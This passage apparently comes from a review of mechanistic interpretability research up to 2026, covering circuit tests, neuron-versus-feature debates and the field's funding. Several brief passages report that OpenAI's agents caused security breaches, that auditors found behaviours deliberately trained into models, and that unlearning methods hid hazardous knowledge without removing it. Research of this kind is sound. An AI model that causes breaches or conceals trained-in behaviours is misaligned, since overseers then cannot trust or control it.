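| Right name appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Right name appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did much better than the model on sentences that its supposed algorithm could not solve. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way the circuit was tested. With everything outside the circuit switched off, the heads that detect repeated names received information only from the second mention of the wrong name, so the circuit always ruled out that name. In the full model, an important head divided its attention between the two repeated names.

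When the researchers searched for new circuits on the altered sentences, they found all the same heads, with some extra connections. The list of heads and most of their roles have therefore held up well. The summary "rule out the repeated name" is incomplete, because it does not explain how the full model usually still gives the right answer when both names are repeated.

### Induction heads and learning from examples

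Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in models of every size, but they measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts later tokens than earlier ones. Most researchers use the term to mean learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested this ability in 12 open models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

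They compared induction heads with function vector heads, which other researchers had discovered a year or two earlier. A function vector is a compact representation of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Adding it to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without any examples. To find the heads that produce such vectors, Yin and Steinhardt

1. recorded each head's average output on prompts with ten correct examples of a task;
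2. shuffled the answers in those examples, so that they no longer showed what the task was;
3. replaced the head's output on the shuffled prompts with the average from step 1, and measured how far this restored the right answer.

In seven of the models, no head ranked in the top 2% for both induction score and function vector score. But heads that scored high on one usually scored fairly high on the other, so removing the top induction heads could also damage the function vector mechanism. Yin and Steinhardt therefore kept the top function vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa.

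In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy on 19 tasks about as much as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads reduced it substantially. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap between them grew with model size.

The result was different on the measure Olsson and colleagues used in 2022. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected that score more than removing function vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. Induction heads therefore still contribute to the score, but in models of up to 7 billion parameters they do not explain most of the ability to learn a task from examples.

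Induction heads may help models acquire in-context learning. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the later function vector heads had behaved like induction heads early on, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that induction helps models learn the more complex function vector mechanism. They did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming, and some function vector heads never had high induction scores.

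### The clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a small transformer adds numbers as if they were hours on a clock, by turning them into angles and combining the angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks and found a second algorithm, which was most common when they fixed the attention to give both numbers equal weight.

Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. The pizza algorithm then takes the average of the two points, which lies inside the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 2 and 6 + 9 both equal 3. Each hour is 30°, so the average of 1 and 2 lies at 45°, and the average of 6 and 9 lies at 225°, on the same line through the centre. The average of every other pair with that sum is on this line too. The network only has to work out which line the average is on, as if finding the right slice of a pizza. A network's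 ordinary neurons can do this, whereas the clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs.

For a pair a and b and a possible answer c, the two algorithms predict these logits:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(½w(a − b))| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the average's distance from the centre. It is 0.97 for 1 and 2 but only 0.26 for 4 and 11, so the network's output should be less confident for the second pair. The average of two opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, falls at the centre, where all the lines meet. A network avoids this problem by using several circles with different spacings.

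When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. As they increased the strength of ordinary attention, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. Only about a third of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles.

This was a problem for universality, the idea that similar networks learn similar circuits. Other researchers disputed that the two algorithms were really different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* found that groups of neurons in both kinds of network respond to answers at roughly regular intervals, such as every fourth number. Combining groups with different intervals narrows the choice to one answer, much as the Chinese remainder theorem can be used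 to identify a number from its remainders.

For *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers trained hundreds of networks and re-examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong's team had published. In both published networks, the signals entering the neurons formed the flat disc that results from adding two points on a circle. The researchers concluded that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

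Their evidence concerns the neurons, whereas Zhong and colleagues also measured differences in the two networks' outputs. Whether the networks use one algorithm or two therefore depends partly on how abstractly one describes their computations. The circles and frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found remain well supported, but researchers now dispute whether the network multiplies sines and cosines to combine the angles.

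### How networks combine permutations

A similar dispute concerned networks that learn to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. Five objects have 120 permutations, and applying two in a row always gives another of the 120. *A Toy Model of Universality* had proposed that networks represent each permutation as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network on the same task and concluded instead that many neurons check a simple fact about the result, such as whether the fifth object ends up in first place. Twenty-five such facts are enough to identify any of the 120 permutations.

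Stander and colleagues supported their account by intervening on the network, but wrote that reaching confident conclusions was "incredibly difficult" even in such a simple setting.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts had described real properties of the neurons but neither explained how the neurons work together. They connected the two accounts by finding that the network learns a small set of vectors, which the matrices swap around.

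They also used a stricter test, in which a program takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation and builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. The program then calculates how far the real network could differ from the idealized one, which gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the real network. Testing all 14,400 pairs of permutations would also give the accuracy, so the explanation is useful only if it makes the calculation faster.

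Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to check every pair. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half, and many of those networks did not fit the explanation. The version based on Stander's account guaranteed nothing for any network, though the researchers conceded that their way of turning it into a proof might have been too pessimistic.

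They also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that they knew could not work as Stander's account described. The effects were still in the same direction as in Stander's results. Passing these interventions was therefore weak evidence for the account, although interventions can still show that an explanation is wrong.

### Finding a fact and editing it

In 2022, Meng and colleagues used activation patching to trace factual recall to the middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL. Their method, ROME, could rewrite a fact by editing one of those layers, and they took its success as further evidence that the model stored facts there. If they were right, tracing a particular fact should show where to edit it.

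Hase and colleagues tested this prediction in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They compared how strong the tracing result was at each layer with how well edits worked there, using ROME, ordinary fine-tuning, and MEMIT, a related method that edited five layers. Some layers are easier to edit than others regardless of which fact is being edited, so they first accounted for the choice of layer. The tracing results then explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation in editing success.

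They also changed the editing problem to make it more like tracing. The relationship was closest when they fine-tuned the model to give the right answer despite noise added to the subject's name, as in the tracing experiment. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

Causal tracing shows that restoring an activation at some point in the model can bring back the right answer, while editing shows that changing the weights there can produce a new one. An edit can override a fact even if the model normally retrieves that fact somewhere else, so a successful edit is poor evidence about where the model stored the original fact. ROME's edits still work, and the tracing measurements are still valid.

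### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even a perfect score may not single out one explanation. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) applied the same idea to circuits, in a setting simple enough to list every candidate explanation and test it. A researcher can first find a circuit and then interpret it, or first propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Both approaches led to several answers:

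- Different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without any error.
- A single circuit had more than one valid interpretation.
- Different algorithms passed the causal test that Geiger's group had developed, which swaps activations between inputs, with a perfect score.
- A single algorithm matched several different parts of the network's activation space equally well.

For example, suppose a network has to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. It could check that at least one is on and that they are not both on. Alternatively, it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", then combine the results. Both procedures always give the same answer, so the outputs don't show which one the network uses. The study found that several candidates can remain even after interventions on the intermediate steps, which should help tell them apart.

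In larger models, the choice of examples adds to the problem. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a core limitation in which replacing examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. The circuit a search finds may therefore be one of several that would have passed the same tests.

### Where the early claims failed

Few of the original observations were wrong. The best candidate is the multiplication step in the clock algorithm, which researchers still dispute.

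More often, researchers drew too broad a conclusion from a real observation. Olsson and colleagues extended a result about predicting later tokens to in-context learning in general. Meng and colleagues took a successful edit as evidence of where a fact was stored. People who relied on feature visualizations assumed that the images a neuron responds to most strongly would show what it does the rest of the time.

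The disputes over the name-finding circuit and permutations are harder to settle with another experiment, because researchers do not agree on what counts as proof. An explanation can score well under one way of switching off the rest of the model and badly under another, or pass an intervention test that a false explanation also passes. Wu and colleagues used more demanding guarantees, but they obtained strong ones for fewer than half of their networks, each of which had a single hidden layer.

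## The founding claims and the return to neurons in 2026

In 2020, *Zoom In* made three speculative claims: that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that weights connect them into understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different models. By late 2026, each claim had a mixed record. The first was also newly disputed, because Nick Cammarata, the essay's second author, now believed the group had misread its main example of superposition.

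### Are features directions?

Many features behave like single directions, as Google DeepMind's probe for harmful requests and Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature showed. But most such experiments concern properties that are present or absent, or that vary along a scale.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange the seven days of the week in a circle. If the days are equally spaced, about 51° apart, and Monday is at 0°, then Tuesday is at 51° and Sunday at 309°. A day's position along the axis through Monday is the cosine of its angle, which is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so a second axis is needed to separate them. Their positions on that axis are the sines of their angles, 0.78 and −0.78. A tilted axis could give all seven days different values, but no single axis can keep them evenly spaced with Sunday next to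 Monday.

Engels and colleagues also asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Changing the activation's position on the circle changed the answer, so the models were using the circle to calculate. The circle can be described with two directions, but neither means much without the other. The 2020 claim therefore needs to allow for features with several dimensions.

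Feature splitting had already raised a more serious question, which is whether a model has one correct list of features. In 2023, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* described dictionary size as a "knob" that sets how finely researchers see the model, but fundamental units should not change with the dictionary size a researcher chooses. The features also depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features were shared across different starting weights. Researchers have good evidence that directions can carry meaning and affect behaviour, but they have not shown that any particular list of directions is the one the model itself uses.

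### How much circuits explain

Researchers have described and tested circuits for many narrow behaviours, so the second claim is true of some parts of some networks. It is much less clear how much of a large model's behaviour these circuits cover, and the available figures measure different things. Anthropic's researchers, for example, got satisfying insight from attribution graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

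Reconstruction error is another limitation of sparse autoencoders. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model usually made its predictions only as good as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Studying a circuit that spans several layers requires several autoencoders, which may do more damage. Bushnaq added that the usual way of reporting loss makes the problem hard to see, because a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0.

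Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Any such percentage depends on what counts as understanding, and researchers have not even agreed on what counts as a circuit. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) set out to explain how training selects some circuits over others, and concluded that it was harder to say where one circuit ends and another begins.

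### Matching parts in different models

The evidence for universality depends on what researchers try to match across models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) found that only 1% to 5% of individual neurons were consistently active on the same text in GPT-2 models trained from different random weights.

Dictionary features seem to match across models more often. Bricken and colleagues found closely matching Arabic-script features in two small transformers, and Anthropic described its learned features as "largely universal" between models. But if two dictionaries for the same model can share only 30% of their features, a missing match between two models may be due to differences between the dictionaries rather than the models.

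Comparisons of whole representations test whether two models represent the same inputs as similar, without matching individual parts. If two of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, for example, the score for that input is 0.2. Using a measure of this kind, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the representations of vision models and language models become more similar as the models become more capable, though the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1.

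Some circuits do recur across models. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in transformers of very different sizes, and both Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 2B use the "Texas" step in the Dallas example. The third claim holds for some features and circuits, but not for most neurons in GPT-2. This counts against treating neurons as a network's natural units, although GPT-2 is much older than the models in the 2026 debate.

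### Cammarata's second look at InceptionV1

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic wrote that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding". Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued the opposite in October 2026 in a 26,000-word essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that the essay attracted wide attention, including from Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

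The essay begins with the car feature from *Zoom In*, which the 2020 group thought the network was storing in dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and attributes the connections to ordinary generalization. Cammarata and Olah had found the circuit in 2019, and Cammarata never saw a second one like it. Another famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata now explains this by the V shape that both contain.

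These corrections remove two examples, but they don't explain why almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer made sense. Cammarata blames the network's architecture. Cammarata retrained the network with changes that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in the retrained last layer easy to interpret.

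Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks mix unrelated features when they run out of neurons, the small versions should have had more such mixtures. Instead, their neurons represented broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one would have several specialized neurons. This is the essay's most direct evidence against superposition as an explanation of polysemantic neurons. But an ImageNet classifier has to distinguish only 1,000 categories, and a language model has to represent far more things than that.

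*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports contrary results from AlexNet, where explanations based on neurons were both less complete and harder to interpret than those based on principal components. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so its neurons may be messy for the architectural reasons Cammarata gives. Even so, the claim that networks are "already clean" cannot apply to every network.

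### One main job per pole

For language models, Cammarata's central idea is "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron extends from what it already detects to something related, and then from there to something else. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then detected "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Copies saved during training show how the letter pattern led to the phrase, but someone who saw only the trained neuron might think the two were unrelated.

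Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Many recent models, including the Qwen models in this research, calculate a neuron's activation by multiplying two numbers:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the input to the layer, and g and u are two lists of weights. If g · x is 3, the first factor is about 2.86. The activation is then about 5.7 when u · x is 2 and about −5.7 when u · x is −2. The activation scales the neuron's fixed output vector, so positive and negative activations push the model in opposite directions. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles.

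In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often alongside minor related ones. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. The 90% figure can't be compared directly with the 1.7% from OpenAI's 2023 project, which used an older model and a different scoring method. The audits also counted each pole separately, so a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one at each pole, would count as two poles with one main job each.

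### Goodfire's companion study

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published the detailed measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

The researchers first tested how much the weak activations matter. In each layer, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for a token and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They concluded that a neuron matters mainly when its activation is extreme, roughly in the top or bottom 3% of its range.

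Next, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier components drove each neuron and how later ones used its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one dominant mode. One neuron's dominant mode was for Colorado, for example, but it also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They acknowledged that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each one. The researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

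- A model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.
- Strong activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the damage caused by removing the neuron, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
- Text written from the description activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

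The third result is impressive, because a description that only summarized known examples might not lead to a stronger example. The first is easier to achieve than it sounds, because random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. If a neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000, and the predictions are wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron is active, they would give about 50 false alarms for every correct detection. Passages on closely related subjects, such as Utah for the Colorado neuron, would be a harder test.

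### What a neuron adds to the output

On 23 November, Anthropic published two papers that approached the question from the output side. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, set aside the unrelated inputs that make neurons look polysemantic and examined what each neuron contributes to the output. They read these contributions with the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a way to read the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers.

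One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active for both a question about a password-cracking program and one about the author of a Gospel. The answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron added "John" in both cases. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but its output has one meaning. An automatic description of when the neuron was active did not mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also addressed two other objections to studying neurons. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts, so a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be interpretable.

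The 1% figure concerns what a neuron adds on one occasion, so it does not check Cammarata's 90%, which came from asking whether everything that strongly activates a pole belongs together. The "John" neuron would do well on the first test but could fail the second. The 1% figure also depends on the Jacobian lens, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey had reported in October that noise from some token positions can corrupt the lens's readings.

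The second paper, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested whether neurons were useful for detecting harmful text and for steering. A Claude agent or a simple search chose neurons by what activated them and what they added to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In steering, they worked about as well as trained methods. Sparse autoencoders had also trailed ordinary probes at detection in earlier work, but neurons have the practical advantage of not requiring a trained dictionary.

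Neurons also helped an auditor discover behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. In another case study, Shone and Dunlap examined "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to remove hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the neurons helped show how.

### Thresholds, concepts and datasets

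Many of the objections concern the threshold above which an activation counts, and Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% estimate depends on it. For instance, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to steam engines and stories of other voyages. Lowering the threshold enough to include the weak responses means the neuron has several related jobs instead of one.

Weak activations could also hide superposition, as Anthropic had suspected of its SoLU models in 2022. Goodfire's experiment partly addresses this concern, because removing the weakest activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. But that figure is an average over ordinary text, so it could hide a large effect on rare kinds of text. By Bushnaq's reasoning, a small rise in loss can also represent a substantial loss of ability.

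The threshold also looks different in other models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token. In the smallest Gemma 3 model it was 37.9% of the neurons, compared with 21.5% in the largest. Larger models thus needed a smaller share, but of a much larger total:

| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
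|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire had also left out an expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rose from about 8% to 18%. These findings are consistent with the claim that each neuron has one job. But hundreds of thousands of neurons may contribute to a prediction, so labelling every neuron would not make the prediction easy to explain.

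What counts as one concept is partly a matter of judgement. Cammarata points out that the same idiom in two languages could count as one concept or two, and a rater who knows the theory of recursive generalization may see a connection that another rater would call a coincidence. Cammarata thinks the exact number of concepts matters less than why they share a neuron. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to disprove, since people can find some link between almost any two ideas.

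In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argued that neuron descriptions should be tested on unfamiliar text, because the purpose of interpretability is to anticipate unfamiliar behaviour. Suggested texts included nonsense, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. A description should also predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

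*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

### Tests that could settle the dispute

The two views may partly describe different places in a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in their neurons. The stream needs compression more because all the layers share it, and interference would cause too much noise if superposition were everywhere. Anthropic's 2022 toy model fits this position because its features overlapped in a layer with no nonlinear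 function, which is more like the residual stream than like MLP neurons. If Linsefors is right, neurons can be readable even though the features in the residual stream still have to be separated.

The clearest evidence for superposition in neurons would be a circuit of the kind *Zoom In* claimed to have found, in which a feature is spread across neurons with unrelated functions and a later component recovers it from their combined activations. Finding several such circuits in a modern language model would be strong evidence against Cammarata's account, while a systematic search that found none would support it.

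Retraining the same model from different random weights would also help distinguish between the two explanations. If networks pack features arbitrarily, a concept should share a neuron with different, unrelated concepts each time. If neurons grow by recursive generalization, the concepts that share a neuron should usually be related, and copies of the model saved during training should show a path from one to the other, as they did for "iy" and "do it yourself". Researchers could also repeat the InceptionV1 size experiment with language models to see whether neurons in smaller models respond to broader categories or to more mixtures of unrelated concepts.

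Any new estimate of how many neurons have one job needs raters who don't know which theory the result would favour, a threshold chosen in advance, and dictionary features judged in the same way. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared neurons with dictionary features in image models and found that people could interpret the dictionary features more easily. In late November 2026, inneratom-ai announced a labelling study of the 90% claim for language models.

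## Universities, nonprofits, companies and money

In 2020, research called "mechanistic interpretability" came mainly from one team at OpenAI and the volunteers in its public chat channel. Anthropic and Goodfire, the two companies behind most of the 2026 research on neurons, did not yet exist. Over the next six years the field gained university groups, workshops, several nonprofits and a startup that OpenAI reportedly considered buying for more than $5 billion.

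### University groups and workshops

By 2024 a few university groups were contributing regularly. David Bau, a co-author of the ROME paper, runs one at Northeastern University. Max Tegmark's group at MIT worked on the pizza algorithm and the circular representation of weekdays. Mor Geva, who proposed that MLP layers act as key-value memories, is at Tel Aviv University. Stanford researchers including Chris Potts worked on causal abstraction and AxBench.

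These groups had no obvious place to meet. A 2023 workshop at MIT was invitation-only, and few people from the newer community submitted papers to BlackboxNLP, although Yonatan Belinkov publicly asked them to. Saphra and Wiegreffe list two workshops that started in 2024. One was at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and its seven organizers included Tegmark, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, and Geva and Atticus Geiger, who came from NLP. The other was the New England Mechanistic Interpretability (NEMI) series, which Bau, Tegmark and four others organized.

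The new workshops partly continued the old division between the two communities, but established NLP researchers often spoke at them, so the communities at least heard about each other's work.

Universities also needed a way to study models too large for their own computers. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project based at Northeastern with funding from the US National Science Foundation, hosts large open models and lets researchers read or change their activations remotely. Researchers don't have to pay for the hardware, but the project can't host models whose weights are secret.

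### A joint agenda

The field's nearest thing to a common program came from Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Its 29 authors gave affiliations at 19 institutions:

| Type | Institutions | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | Harvard, Imperial College London, King's College London, Melbourne, MIT, Northeastern, Tel Aviv | 9 |
| Companies | Anthropic, Goodfire, Google DeepMind, Leap Laboratories | 7 |
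| Nonprofits and other groups | Apollo Research, Decode Research, EleutherAI, FAR AI, MATS, METR, Pr(AI)²R, Timaeus | 13 |

Fewer than a third of the authors had university affiliations. Six of the 13 authors in the table's last row worked at Apollo Research, which coordinated the paper, so the table overstates the nonprofits' share of the field. No author listed OpenAI as an affiliation.

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding of the mechanisms behind a network's decisions by what it lets people do, such as predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or control it more precisely. They divide reverse engineering into three steps: splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. When a description fails its test, either the description or the original split may be wrong. These failures are hard to interpret because, they conclude,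 current ways of splitting networks lack solid theoretical foundations.

The paper describes probing as a second approach, in which researchers start with a concept and look for the parts of the network that represent it. It also covers applications and "socio-technical" problems, such as how to make technical results useful to governments.

Apollo Research combined the contributors' views on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt. According to a note at the front, the paper does not necessarily reflect the views of any individual author or institution. It is therefore better evidence of which problems researchers recognized than of agreement about which to work on first.

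### What the nonprofits contributed

Redwood Research identified the name-finding circuit and developed causal scrubbing. It left the field after its own test gave disappointing results. The other nonprofits did more varied work.

Lee Sharkey, who had worked on Conjecture's early sparse autoencoders (SAEs), developed "end-to-end" SAEs with colleagues at Apollo Research. An SAE is ordinarily trained to reproduce a layer's activations. An end-to-end SAE is instead trained to keep the model's final predictions the same when its reconstruction replaces those activations, so there is less incentive to devote features to details that don't affect those predictions.

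EleutherAI, which began as a group of volunteers on Discord, trained the Pythia models and released copies saved throughout their training. Researchers later used these copies to find when induction heads and function vector heads appeared. In 2024 EleutherAI announced TopK SAEs for every layer of Llama 3 8B.

Decode Research runs the Neuronpedia website. Timaeus studies how structure forms inside a network during training and has worked on this with the mathematician Daniel Murfet. Transluce makes Docent, a program for analyzing the behaviour of AI agents.

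Much of this work is infrastructure, which is easy to overlook in a history of discoveries. The independent tests of SAEs, for example, relied heavily on public models, public dictionaries and Neuronpedia's labels.

### Goodfire

Eric Ho, Tom McGrath and Dan Balsam founded Goodfire in 2024. McGrath had started DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, and Ho and Balsam came from RippleMatch, a recruiting company. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) described a plan to sell developers tools for debugging and editing AI models. The announcement included praise from Nick Cammarata, who later joined the company.

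Two larger rounds followed, which the company announced in Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* and Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*:

| Date | Amount raised | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners |
| April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures |
| February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital |

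The last round valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion and brought its total funding to $207 million in about 18 months. Anthropic invested in the 2025 round, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable. A fund that Menlo Ventures leads jointly with Anthropic had already invested in the first round, according to a Menlo partner in *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think*.

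Goodfire's first platform, Ember, let customers directly inspect and change a model's features. Its successor, Silico, adds an AI agent that plans and runs experiments. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* gives Silico's price for businesses as $1,000 per user per month. Goodfire also sends engineers to work with customers on research projects that can cost a million dollars or more. The company planned lower prices and grants for safety researchers.

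The company applies the same methods to scientific models, which may have learned things that scientists don't know. Before Goodfire, McGrath co-wrote similar research that extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the game-playing program AlphaZero and taught them to a grandmaster. With the Arc Institute, Goodfire looked for biological concepts in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. It also found a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease by examining the company Prima Mente's model for epigenetic data (chemical marks that affect how genes are used).

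Goodfire called the Alzheimer's result the first major finding in natural science to come from reverse engineering a foundation model. Interpretability produced the hypothesis, but a biomarker's medical value depends on how well it identifies the disease in new patients, which researchers can measure without looking inside the model. Scientific applications therefore have an advantage over much of the field, because researchers can check the explanation against an outside test.

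Goodfire reported halving a language model's hallucinations, or invented statements, by using interpretability during reinforcement learning. Its *Understand and debug your AI model* reports that feedback from a model's internals increased the number of viable candidate materials the model generated by about 30%. Goodfire sells these methods, and the figures measure how useful they are. A method could improve a model in this way even if it explained the model's computation incompletely.

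### The talks with OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand why its AI agents had caused security breaches. During this period, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times about a possible acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. They explored a price at least four times Goodfire's February valuation.

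The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire reportedly declined to sell because it thought it could do more good as a separate company. Goodfire later partnered with OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named it as one of four outside organizations that would work inside OpenAI, alongside Apollo Research, METR and Transluce.

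Goodfire's researchers were to examine the internals of OpenAI's models to monitor and debug training runs. They would report their findings mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire would also publish some of them. Mowshowitz welcomed the help but thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. This affects how independent the assessment is, because Goodfire sells interpretability services and one of its investors is a rival of OpenAI.

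### How large the field is

Nobody has a precise count of mechanistic interpretability researchers. In 2020, Chris Olah counted about 10 researchers in one community with their own active circuits projects. By July 2025, the field had hundreds of researchers, according to a rough estimate that covers far more institutions. The two figures count different things, but if "hundreds" means at least 200, they suggest that the field grew at least twentyfold in five years.

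The count depends even more on how the field is defined. Saphra and Wiegreffe classified papers by community, based on how the lead authors had entered the field and whom they worked with. This rule would exclude studies by NLP groups that a count of every paper examining a model's internals would include. Because many NLP researchers have adopted the newer label "mechanistic interpretability", some of the growth found by searching for that phrase would reflect only a change of name.

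Review articles are a cruder measure, but they depend less on the label. Sharkey and colleagues list nine recent reviews of mechanistic interpretability and related topics, seven of them from 2024. By then, several groups thought there was enough research to need summarizing, although reviews can also multiply because a subject is fashionable. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote the Cornell Tech professor Sasha Rush, who observed that mechanistic interpretability excited prospective PhD students most.

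### Whether funders and laboratories set the topics

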